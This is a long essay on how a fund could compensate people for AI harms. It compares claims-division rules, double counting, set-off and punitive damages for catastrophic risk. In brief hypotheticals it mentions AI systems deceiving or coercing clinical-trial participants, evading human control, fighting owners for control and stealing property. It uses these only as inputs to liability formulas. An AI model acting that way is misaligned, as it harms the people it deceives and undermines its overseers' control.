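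Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that talk of extinction has pushed present harms aside. Critics blame it for hype, for the influence of technology executives and for laws aimed at the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it caused any of these. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.)

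Brauner and Chan argue that AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks have common causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems too soon. One health system wanted its software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software directed less care to them than they needed. Independent audits could catch mistakes of this kind and might also catch a system that was evading human control.

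This is a good reason to pay for audits, but audits prevent future harm and do not compensate the patients who have already gone without care. A fund could support every measure on Brauner and Chan's list and still have to choose between paying for another safety project and compensating a victim.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how narratives about AI affect public opinion. In three online experiments in 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, and how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

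The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
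| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger repeat. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

So a few headlines about extinction probably do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments show little about budgets. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a fund that spends more on one has less left for the other. Reading five headlines is also different from being lobbied for years, and the participants were not the officials and donors who decide where money goes.

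Focusing on present harms may even be the better way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The non-profit that controls OpenAI has budgeted for both job losses and catastrophic risks from AI. In May 2026 it committed an initial $250 million to research on jobs, help for workers and communities facing displacement, and new ways to share AI's gains, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). Soon afterwards, Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In this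 case concern about catastrophe has not crowded out concern about jobs. But these are first instalments, and the foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years.

### Small harms that add up

The two groups would compete less for the money if present harms could also lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive" risk for the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or cripples humanity. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

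Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made people distrust the news, and badly secured household devices let criminals into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot because they no longer believe their governments, and countries drift into war because they are too busy with their own troubles to cooperate. No AI system had this outcome as its goal, and none could have caused it alone.

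One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but the world recovered, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely her scenario is, but she thinks it no less plausible than the decisive kind and calls for computer simulations to study it.

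If she is right, paying some of the people already harmed would also protect the girl. In the 2040 story, governments try a universal basic income that falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. A windfall fund that supported laid-off workers could remove one source of the instability. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer work together against greater dangers.

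This gives the girl a reason to let some, but not all, harmed people go first. Kasirzadeh says that only some social harms could contribute to a collapse. Mass unemployment plausibly could, while refunding one retired man in Ohio would do almost nothing for global stability. A fund that used this reasoning would rank people by how much trouble their losses might cause. It would pay a city full of angry former call centre workers before a man who had lost his savings and told nobody, even though he can prove that someone wronged him and they may not be able to.

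## What would each rule for dividing the fund pay?

A fund could avoid ranking people in this way by using a formula. Economists have studied such formulas since 1982, when Barry O'Neill mathematically described what they now call a claims problem, in which several people have claims on a sum too small to pay them all in full. A rule calculates each person's payment from the size of the fund and the list of claims. In the standard model, set out in Thomson (2014), *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, nobody receives a negative amount or more than her claim, and the payments use up the whole fund.

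The rules for dividing the fund don't depend on whether a claim is justified. The calculations below therefore treat exposure to risk as a valid claim with a monetary value, although the case for calling it a loss is weak.

### Three creditors and a garment

One of the oldest examples comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a foundational text of Jewish law. A man dies owing three women 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves only 200, they get 50, 75 and 75. The table compares this division with the results of three other rules.

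| Rule | Woman owed 100 | Woman owed 200 | Woman owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.33 | 66.67 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66.67 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |

In the definitions below, c is a person's claim and λ is whatever number makes the payments add up to the fund.

- The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of her claim, λ × c.
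- The equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, λ, except that anyone who claims less than λ gets only her claim.
- The equal losses rule leaves everyone short by the same amount, so each person gets c − λ, or nothing if her claim is smaller than λ.
- The Talmud rule works like equal awards until people have received half their claims. If there is more money than that, it works like equal losses.

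The Talmud gives only the figures, and scholars argued about them for nearly two thousand years, with one suspecting a copying error. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler (1985) found the explanation in another passage, where two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

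Any two of the three women share their joint payment in the same way. The women owed 100 and 200 get 125 between them. The first can claim only 100 of this, so she concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any list of debts, exactly one division follows this rule for every pair of creditors.

### Eight billion claimants

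Suppose a windfall fund holds $100 billion. Each of the world's 8 billion people has an exposure claim of $10,000, which is a 1 percent chance of death multiplied by an assumed value of $1 million per life. Five million of them have also each lost $20,000 to a deployed AI system, as the man in Ohio did, so they each claim $30,000.

The exposure claims add up to $80 trillion and the realised losses to $100 billion, for a total of $80.1 trillion. The fund is just large enough to repay every realised loss, but it would cover only about 0.12 percent of all the claims.

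The next table shows what each rule pays. In the last two columns, the fund divides its money between two pools, one for all the exposure claims and one for all the realised losses, and then shares each pool equally. A harmed person receives money from both pools.

| Rule | Separate claims: exposed only | Separate claims: also harmed | Two pools: exposed only | Two pools: also harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
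| Proportional | $12.48 | $37.45 | $12.48 | $37.45 |
| Equal awards | $12.50 | $12.50 | $6.25 | $10,006.25 |
| Talmud | $12.50 | $12.50 | $6.25 | $10,006.25 |
| Equal losses | $0 | $20,000 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Realised harm first | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Proportional division is the rule most used in practice, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026). Aumann and Maschler explain that it focuses on "dollars rather than people", so it treats every dollar of debt the same. In this example, it would pay as much for a dollar of risk as for a dollar of savings that somebody has actually lost. The man in Ohio would get $12.48 for being exposed to the risk and $24.97 for the $20,000 he lost.

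Equal awards gives each person the same amount, up to the size of their claim. The medieval philosopher Maimonides adopted it for bankrupt estates, where it protects people with small claims. Here it would pay everyone an equal dividend. Choosing this rule means accepting that once two people's claims both exceed the payment, the difference between their claims doesn't matter.

The Talmud rule pays the same $12.50, because it departs from equal awards only when somebody has received half her claim. That would take $5,000 per person, or a fund of $40 trillion. Aumann and Maschler think the halfway point matters psychologically, because a creditor who gets less than half writes off the debt and is glad of whatever comes, while one who gets more than half thinks about what is missing. They add that it would be unjust to put creditors on different sides of that line. This is plausible for people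 who lent money, but less so for the girl in Azerbaijan, who can't write off a $10,000 claim she doesn't know she has.

The equal-losses rule takes $10,000 off every claim, which wipes out the exposure claims and leaves each harmed person, including the man in Ohio, with $20,000. He gets more than the exposed people only because his total claim is larger. The rule treats someone unpaid for a risk as being just as short of money as someone unpaid for a theft.

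The equal-losses rule also rewards exaggeration. A harmed person who added $1,000 to her claim would get almost $1,000 more, compared with $1.25 more under proportional division and no increase under equal awards.

Paying realised harm first is the only rule that treats a loss as different in kind from a risk. It pays for any realised loss, however small, before any exposure, however dangerous. Someone who lost $50 to a scam chatbot would be paid before a person facing a 50 percent chance of death.

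O'Neill also studied a rule based on people arriving in random order. The fund pays each person in full until the money runs out, and the rule gives everyone their average payment over all possible orders. In any one order, the fund would pay about 10 million people, roughly one in 800, and the rest would get nothing. The averages come to about $12.48 and $37.45, the same as under proportional division. This is expected, since Thomson reports that the two rules converge as the same claims repeat across more and more people. A real queue wouldn't be random, however, because people who follow AI news would get there first.

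### Why the small claims swamp the rest

There are 1,600 exposed people for every harmed one, and each exposure claim is half the size of a realised loss, so the exposure claims total 800 times the realised losses. Under proportional division, about 12 cents of every $100 the fund spends would repay realised losses. The fund would need the whole $80.1 trillion to repay the man in Ohio in full under this rule.

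Compared with paying realised harm first, an equal dividend pays the five million people already harmed nearly $20,000 less each. Everyone else, exposed to the risk but not yet harmed, gets only $12.50 more.

Economists have proposed several minimum payments that a fair rule should guarantee, but these protections fail here too. One of those in Thomson's survey gives each of n claimants at least one nth of her claim or of the fund, whichever is smaller. That guarantee is worth having when there are three creditors, but with eight billion claimants, the man in Ohio is guaranteed only $30,000 divided by eight billion, which is far less than a cent.

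Under equal awards, the size of the risk makes no difference once the chance of death reaches one in 80,000. At $1 million a life, that chance gives everybody a $12.50 claim, and the payment stays at $12.50 whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. The swamping results only from the number of people exposed, so a more accurate estimate of the danger would not prevent it.

### One claimant or eight billion?

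The Talmud rule pays the man in Ohio $12.50 if people claim one by one and $10,006.25 if the fund treats the two kinds of claim as two claimants. In the second case, exposed people together claim $80 trillion and harmed people together claim $100 billion. Each group claims at least the entire $100 billion fund, so neither concedes any of it and they split it equally. This gives $10,000 for each realised loss and $6.25 for each exposure.

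Aumann and Maschler have some textual support for this kind of pooling. The Jerusalem Talmud, a separate collection, explains the case of the three women by having the two larger creditors join forces against the smallest. Economists have also studied claims problems in which people belong to unions, and Thomson describes a version of equal awards designed for these problems.

Proportional division and paying realised harm first are the only rules in the table that give the same answer either way. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) notes that resistance to merging and splitting is one of the main formal arguments for proportional division. Equal losses is the least stable rule. With two pools, the exposed have by far the larger claim, so they take the whole fund and the harmed get nothing.

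The payments also depend on which side's claims are pooled. If the fund pooled only the realised losses, the harmed would count as one claimant among eight billion, and under equal awards they would share a total of $12.50. If it pooled only the exposure claims, each harmed person would recover her $20,000 to within a cent, and the eight billion exposed people would share a total of about $20,000.

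Anyone who uses the pools has to justify them first. The best reason for pooling the exposed people is that they share a single risk, while five million frauds and dismissals are separate events. But pooling makes the girl's payment depend on how many other people share her danger, which Francis rejects in the argument about the New Yorkers.

The number of pools is also hard to defend. Suppose the fund made separate pools for lost jobs, wrongful decisions and fraud, each with a third of the realised losses. Equal awards would then give $25 billion to each of these pools and to the pool for exposed people. Each harmed person would get $15,000 instead of $10,000, even though their losses had not changed. The Talmud rule would still pay $10,000, because it stops at half of each smaller claim.

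But pooling fails the test that made the Talmud rule attractive. Suppose a harmed person and one who is only exposed receive $10,012.50 between them. By the garment principle, the exposed person would concede $12.50 and they would split the other $10,000 equally, so the exposed person would get $5,000. The pooled version gives that person $6.25. Aumann and Maschler limit pooling for a similar reason. If the dead man leaves only 100 and the two larger creditors pool their claims, the woman owed least gets 50 and the others get 25 each. In such cases, Aumann and Maschler drop the pools and divide the money equally.

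### Changing the risk

The 1 percent in the example is an assumption, and current estimates range from far below to far above it. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1, 5 and 10 percent by the same dates if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A windfall large enough to fill the fund would probably mean that progress had been fast, so the higher figures seem more suitable.

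These are the chances of a catastrophe, which some people might survive. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill between a tenth of humanity and everyone, the average person's chance of dying in it is between 1 and 10 percent.

Other figures are higher. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the question with a median answer of 5 percent had a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That question covered a permanent loss of control over the future as well as extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) records estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, in 2026 put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the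 risk at about 50 percent without giving a date.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study's 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A 10 percent chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, gives each person a one in 80,000 chance of dying.

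The table shows what proportional division pays at different levels of personal risk, with a $100 billion fund and $1 million for a life.

| Personal chance of death | Exposure claim | Paid to someone exposed only | Paid to someone also harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80,000 | $12.50 | $6.25 | $10,006.25 |
| 0.08% | $800 | $12.31 | $320.00 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $12.48 | $37.45 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $12.50 | $17.50 |
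| 10% | $100,000 | $12.50 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $12.50 | $13.00 |

If the risk of catastrophe is one in 80,000, the exposure claims add up to $100 billion, the same as the realised losses, so each kind of claim gets half the fund. If the risk is 0.08 percent, lower than most of the estimates above, the harmed person gets less than 2 percent of what she lost.

Beyond that point, a higher risk adds almost nothing to what exposed people receive. Raising the risk from 0.08 to 50 percent increases the girl's payment by 19 cents and reduces the Ohio man's by $307. Whether the risk is set at 1 or 10 percent would therefore mainly affect how small his payment is.

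### Changing the value of a life

A higher value of life has the same effect as a higher risk. Jones's $100,000 is based on an American value of life of $10 million. At that value, a 1 percent risk gives the same payments as a 10 percent risk does in the table, and the man in Ohio gets $15.

The results get much worse if the fund values lives differently in different countries. Suppose it values a life at $10 million in the United States and $1 million everywhere else. An American who has lost nothing then has an exposure claim of $100,000, while a call centre worker in Manila who has lost $20,000 in wages has a total claim of $30,000. Proportional division would pay the American more than three times as much as the worker. The equal-losses rule would pay the worker nothing until each of 340 million Americans had received $70,000, a total of nearly $24 trillion.

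The equal awards rule avoids this because differences between large claims don't affect its payments. Paying realised harm first also avoids it, as long as the fund then shares any remaining money equally.

### When there is money left over

If the fund pays for realised harm first, the girl in Azerbaijan gets nothing only if the losses use up the whole fund. In the Windfall Clause's worked example, a single company owes $488 billion for the year. Repaying $100 billion of losses would leave $388 billion, or about $48.50 for every person alive, compared with about $61 if nobody had priority. That $12.50 difference would stay the same however large the fund grew.

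A smaller fund makes the choice much harsher. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly considered giving the American government was worth about $42.6 billion. If the shares sold for that much, the money could repay each harmed person $8,520 and leave nothing for anyone else, or it could pay everyone in the world about $5.33 once.

The number of harmed people matters just as much. If 25 million people had each lost $20,000, their combined losses of $500 billion would use up the whole $488 billion. Mass unemployment could easily produce more claims than that. The fund would also have to hold money back for future losses, as the asbestos trusts did, so the dividend might arrive years after the first harmed people are compensated.

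### Mixed designs

A fund can use different rules for different parts of its money. Thomson describes rules that sort claimants into ranked classes and pay each class in full before the next gets anything, and others that guarantee everyone a minimum and then divide what remains. The next table applies several combinations to the two funds. If a design reserves more for losses than the harmed can claim, the excess goes into the dividend.

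| Design | $100bn fund: harmed | $100bn fund: everyone else | $488bn fund: harmed | $488bn fund: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend only | $12.50 | $12.50 | $61 | $61 |
| $5 each, then the rest in proportion to claims | $27 | $12.49 | $173 | $61 |
| Half of each loss, then an equal dividend | $10,006 | $6.25 | $10,055 | $55 |
| Half the fund reserved for losses | $10,006 | $6.25 | $20,049 | $49 |
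| 90% of the fund reserved for losses | $18,001 | $1.25 | $20,049 | $49 |
| All losses, then an equal dividend | $20,000 | $0 | $20,049 | $49 |

The second design comes from a family of compromise rules in Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*. The fund pays everyone a fixed baseline, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to what each person is still owed. A baseline of zero gives proportional division, and a high enough baseline gives equal awards. The compromise doesn't help here, though it may be sensible for creditors of a bankrupt firm, because both of the rules it combines let the exposure claims swamp the losses. Whatever the baseline, a $100 billion fund would pay a harmed person between $12.50 and $37.45.

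Reserving a share for each group solves the problem, because the eight billion people exposed to risk can't claim money set aside for the five million already harmed. This rule depends on the assumption that both groups deserve something even when money is very short. Someone also has to choose the shares, since no formula can determine the right ones. In the $100 billion fund, each extra percentage point reserved for losses gives each harmed person $200 more and costs everybody 12.5 cents.

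The Talmud rule with two pools would pay half the losses, which is equivalent to capping each repair at 50 percent. This looks generous if the fund holds $100 billion but arbitrary if it holds $488 billion, because the man in Ohio would still be missing $10,000 of his savings while the fund sent $55 to every billionaire.

A cap makes more sense for very large losses. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to the deepfake video call, as much as 1,250 people who lost $20,000 each. A fund that repaid at most $50,000 of any loss would still cover the man's whole claim, but it would pay Arup only $50,000 and leave more for households. The cap assumes that a dollar matters more to a retired man than to a multinational, so it takes account of need as well as loss.

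The fund could also pool the exposure claims and cap their total at the size of the fund. Aumann and Maschler point out that any part of a debt exceeding the whole estate might well be considered irrelevant, since "you cannot get more than there is". With a $100 billion fund, proportional division would then give each pool half. With a $488 billion fund, it would repay about $16,600 of each $20,000 loss and leave about $51 for each exposed person. This works better than the Talmud rule as the fund grows, but it still depends on treating eight billion people as one claimant.

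Repairing losses first and then paying an equal dividend is the simplest of these designs. It treats losses as debts and the rest of the money as common property, so nobody has to estimate the chance of catastrophe or put a price on a life. With the larger fund, it pays the same as either of the reserved shares. With the smaller one, it pays the girl nothing, and its supporters have to say that $12.50 for her matters less than $20,000 for him, even if her family is poor and he is not.

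Experiments give some idea of which divisions people would accept. Thomson reports that in one study by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl, people judging a dispute tended to favour proportional division when the claims were similar and moved towards equal awards when the claims were far apart. People's answers also depend on how the problem is described. Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert asked people to divide what was left of a bankrupt firm among its investors, and to share out pensions when there was too little money to pay retirees in full. The answers were closer to proportional for the firm and closer to equal for the pensions.

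## Where does double counting arise, and how can it be avoided?

Every division rule starts from a list of claims, so the payments will be wrong if one loss is listed twice. This mistake is easy to make when the same people are both harmed and exposed, but people can also suspect double counting where there isn't any.

### Two ways to pay $10 million

Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 to fraud. A fund could pay each of them $10 now, which is the expected loss. Or it could wait and pay $10,000 to each victim, of whom there will be about 1,000. Either way, it should expect to pay $10 million. For n people, a chance p and a loss L,

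n × (p × L) = (n × p) × L

Paying everyone for the risk of fraud costs $10 million, and repaying the victims has an expected cost of another $10 million. A fund that does both spends an expected $20 million to cover $10 million of expected fraud.

Taking the $10 back out of each victim's $10,000 saves only $10,000 in all, so the fund still spends $19.99 million. Nearly all the extra money has gone to the 999,000 people who lost nothing and were already protected by the promise to repay victims. The fund therefore has to choose one method or mix the two before it pays anyone. For example, it could pay everyone $4 and each victim $6,000, which again comes to $10 million.

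A dividend is different because it has nothing to do with fraud. If everyone gets $10 because AI's wealth belongs to everyone, a fraud victim can keep it and still collect $10,000 in compensation. But if the fund based the $10 on the chance of being defrauded, the payment is for that risk, even if the fund calls it a dividend.

### Belonging to both groups

Suppose the laid-off woman has lost $20,000 in wages and also faces a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. These are separate losses, because she would be in as much danger if her employer rehired her and paid the missing wages, and she would still be short $20,000 if the danger disappeared. Claiming for both is therefore not double counting, though the fund may have other reasons to reject the claim for exposure.

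The answer changes if she was paid for the risk of losing her job. Suppose the fund gave her $1,000 in 2027 for a 5 percent chance of losing $20,000 in wages, and her employer laid her off in 2028. The $1,000 counts toward that loss, so she should get the remaining $19,000. Telling her that the $1,000 had settled her claim would be as callous as turning Jeb away in Endörfer's air travel case. Each claim has to name the harm, because a claim for "exposure to AI" is too vague to check for double counting.

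### Fear, need and safety spending

A fund can pay for some fear twice if it uses the value of a statistical life to price a risk and then pays separately for fear of the same risk. That value is based partly on the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, which probably includes some compensation for worry.

In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court case of six railway workers with asbestosis, the trial judge had told the jury that it could award damages for a reasonable fear of cancer, but not for cancer itself or for an increased risk of it. The federal government, supporting the railway, argued that the workers should wait until they got cancer to seek damages for that fear. Under the separate-disease rule, which most American courts follow, the deadline for suing runs separately for each asbestos disease, so a worker who later got cancer could sue again.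 The Court replied that a worker who never got cancer would then receive nothing for his fear.

The jury heard that about one in ten people with asbestosis die of mesothelioma. If ten workers could each collect a tenth of the damages for that cancer in advance, and the one who developed it could then sue for the full amount, the railway would pay for two cancers. It would avoid paying twice if it compensated workers for their fear now and for cancer only if they later developed it.

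A fund can also count the same hardship twice, once as an injury and again as a need. Suppose the laid-off woman used to earn $30,000 a year, spent all of it on rent and food, and now lives on $10,000 in benefits. She has lost $20,000, and she is $20,000 short of what she needs. If one office pays compensation and another pays aid, she could get $20,000 from each and end up with $50,000. The fund can avoid this by compensating her loss first and then assessing what she still needs. It may still pay poor people before rich ones, because paying someone sooner does not mean paying her twice.

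Safety spending raises the opposite problem, in which a company gets credit twice for one payment. Suppose an AI system would do $100 million of expected harm, and its developer spends $30 million on safeguards that reduce this to $40 million. If the developer pays for the risk it creates, the safeguards have already cut its bill to $40 million. Subtracting the $30 million as well would leave it paying only $10 million for $40 million of expected harm. Precautions that a developer already owes can't count as compensation, so credit makes sense only for extra protection that hasn't already lowered its bill.

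### One loss, several payers

When several payers cover the same loss, courts apply set-off, subtracting what a person has already received for the loss from what they can claim. If the man in Ohio lost $20,000 and his bank refunded $5,000, the fund would owe him at most $15,000.

Set-off doesn't require a victim to collect a share from everyone responsible. Carl Butler, one of the six railway workers, breathed asbestos for three months at the railway and worked with it elsewhere for 33 years. The railway still had to pay his damages in full and try to recover a share from the others, though the court reduced the workers' awards for settlements they had reached with other companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a victim can choose which defendant to sue but can "never collect more than the full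 damages".

Insurance that victims bought themselves is harder to deal with. American courts have traditionally refused to subtract it from damages, because a wrongdoer shouldn't profit from the victim's caution. That reason doesn't apply to a fund that isn't the wrongdoer, and Congress told the original September 11 fund to subtract life insurance and pensions. The drawback is that people who paid premiums for years get less from the fund than people who didn't.

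The fund should subtract from a victim's compensation only money the victim has already received. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A victim could wait years for an insurer that turns out to owe nothing. It would be better for the fund to pay first and take over the victim's right to recover the money from whoever owes it.

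People can also pay twice for protection against the same injury. A patient who already has health insurance pays again if liability insurance raises the price of a medical AI product. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making companies liable without fault would greatly increase this duplicate coverage, and that the cost to potential victims could exceed the benefit of any added safety.

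Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the damage. A windfall fund would have to subtract their payments too.

Set-off needs more care when the fund can repay only part of each loss. Suppose it can afford to repay half, and two men have each lost $20,000, but a bank has refunded one of them $10,000.

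| When the fund subtracts the refund | Man with a refund: paid by the fund | Man with a refund: total | Man without: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying the 50 percent | $5,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| After applying the 50 percent | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Under either method, neither man gets more than he lost. Subtracting afterwards treats them equally and makes the money go further, but it gives people less reason to press their banks for a refund. That objection mostly disappears if the fund itself takes over the claims against the banks.

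### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

All these overlaps concern losses that someone can pay for afterwards, so they don't include extinction. A company that killed a million people would also go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging for such uninsurable risks earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's ordinary compensation. A company would pay them after causing a small harm that showed something much worse could have happened.

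Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company withdraws the system. But when the company released it, it couldn't have been sure that the failure would be so limited.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages in each case:

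S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm when the company trained or released the system.
- CP is this victim's own loss.
- CT is the total harm of the ordinary, payable kind that the company could expect to cause.
- EP measures how far preventing this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve her expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
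- EA is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and a court values each life at $1 million. N is then $8 billion. If a patient's $100,000 injury is half a percent of the expected payable harm and her case is typical, her share of N is $40 million.

Charging the company both sums doesn't double count, because the $100,000 is for her illness and the $40 million is for a different harm that didn't happen. Dividing N among the victims also keeps each of them from suing for the whole $8 billion.

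The formula's result depends on whether CT is the harm the company could expect or the harm it actually did. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that the system would injure anyone before the company withdrew it. If courts charge $8 billion only when someone is injured, the company can expect to pay $800 million for an $8 billion risk. To raise the expected payment to $8 billion, courts would have to charge $80 billion when someone is injured. Weil defines CT as expected harm, which gives $80 billion, but also suggests that juries could estimate the harm the system has done, which gives $8 billion.

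For a larger risk, such as the 1 percent chance of extinction used in earlier examples, N would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil acknowledges that the method needs small accidents to be far more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but the limit falls to ten times that sum if there are ten. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that courts will drop this requirement without new legislation.

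The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a simpler formula. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it, and Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, would make companies pay more the closer an accident came to that. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

Here H is the victims' loss, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. The exponent n is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing property. If M is $1 million, F is 2 and the victims lost $100,000, the company owes $8.8 million if three conditions contributed and about $282 million if all eight did.

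Hanson's formula gives judges and juries less freedom, but Weil finds it arbitrary. It weighs every condition equally, and a condition such as self-improvement may be only partly met. It also doesn't estimate the risk itself, so nobody could tell whether a company had paid too little for a danger or paid for it twice.

### The victim or everyone who shared the risk?

If the patient kept the whole $40 million, she would be collecting for a danger to eight billion people, herself included. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) describes how American states have dealt with similar windfalls. Eight had laws that sent part of some punitive awards to someone other than the plaintiff. In Iowa, a victim keeps the whole award if the company's conduct was aimed at her specifically. Otherwise she keeps at most a quarter after costs, and the rest goes to a public trust that pays for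 things like legal help for poor people. Ohio had no such law, but in a case against an insurer that had cut off payments for a woman who died of cancer, the state's highest court gave the plaintiff $10 million of a $30 million award and sent the rest, after lawyers' fees, to cancer research.

Sharkey would go further and have juries separate the plaintiff's own damages from "societal" damages for other people the company harmed. Her proposal fits best when those people could in principle come forward, such as co-workers hurt by the same company policy. But people exposed to a catastrophe that didn't happen may have lost nothing. In the clinical trial example, each would be due $1, and sending it could easily cost more.

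Hanson added a note in June 2024 saying that most of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. (He wrote that the victims should get little more than D, but D is the whole sum, so he presumably meant H.) Weil would put part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would probably help the exposed people more than giving them a dollar each.

The victim must keep enough of the award to have a reason to sue. In *Found Money?*, Daughety and Reinganum found, using an economic model, that when the state takes a share of the award, the two sides settle for less and go to trial less often. Suppose the patient would keep only $10 million of her $40 million. She and the company would both gain by settling privately for $20 million, and the public would get nothing. A law that also took a share of settlements would make this harder.

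The punitive damages are meant to make companies careful, and they do so no matter who receives the money. For this reason, *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* argues that a state may safely redirect damages imposed purely to deter. So once the patient has her $100,000 and a reasonable reward for suing, the people exposed to catastrophic risk have no automatic right to the rest. A government could also use it to repay the man in Ohio.

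### Fees for risk

Trout (2024) proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted, which gives them a reason to answer honestly if they expect most others to.

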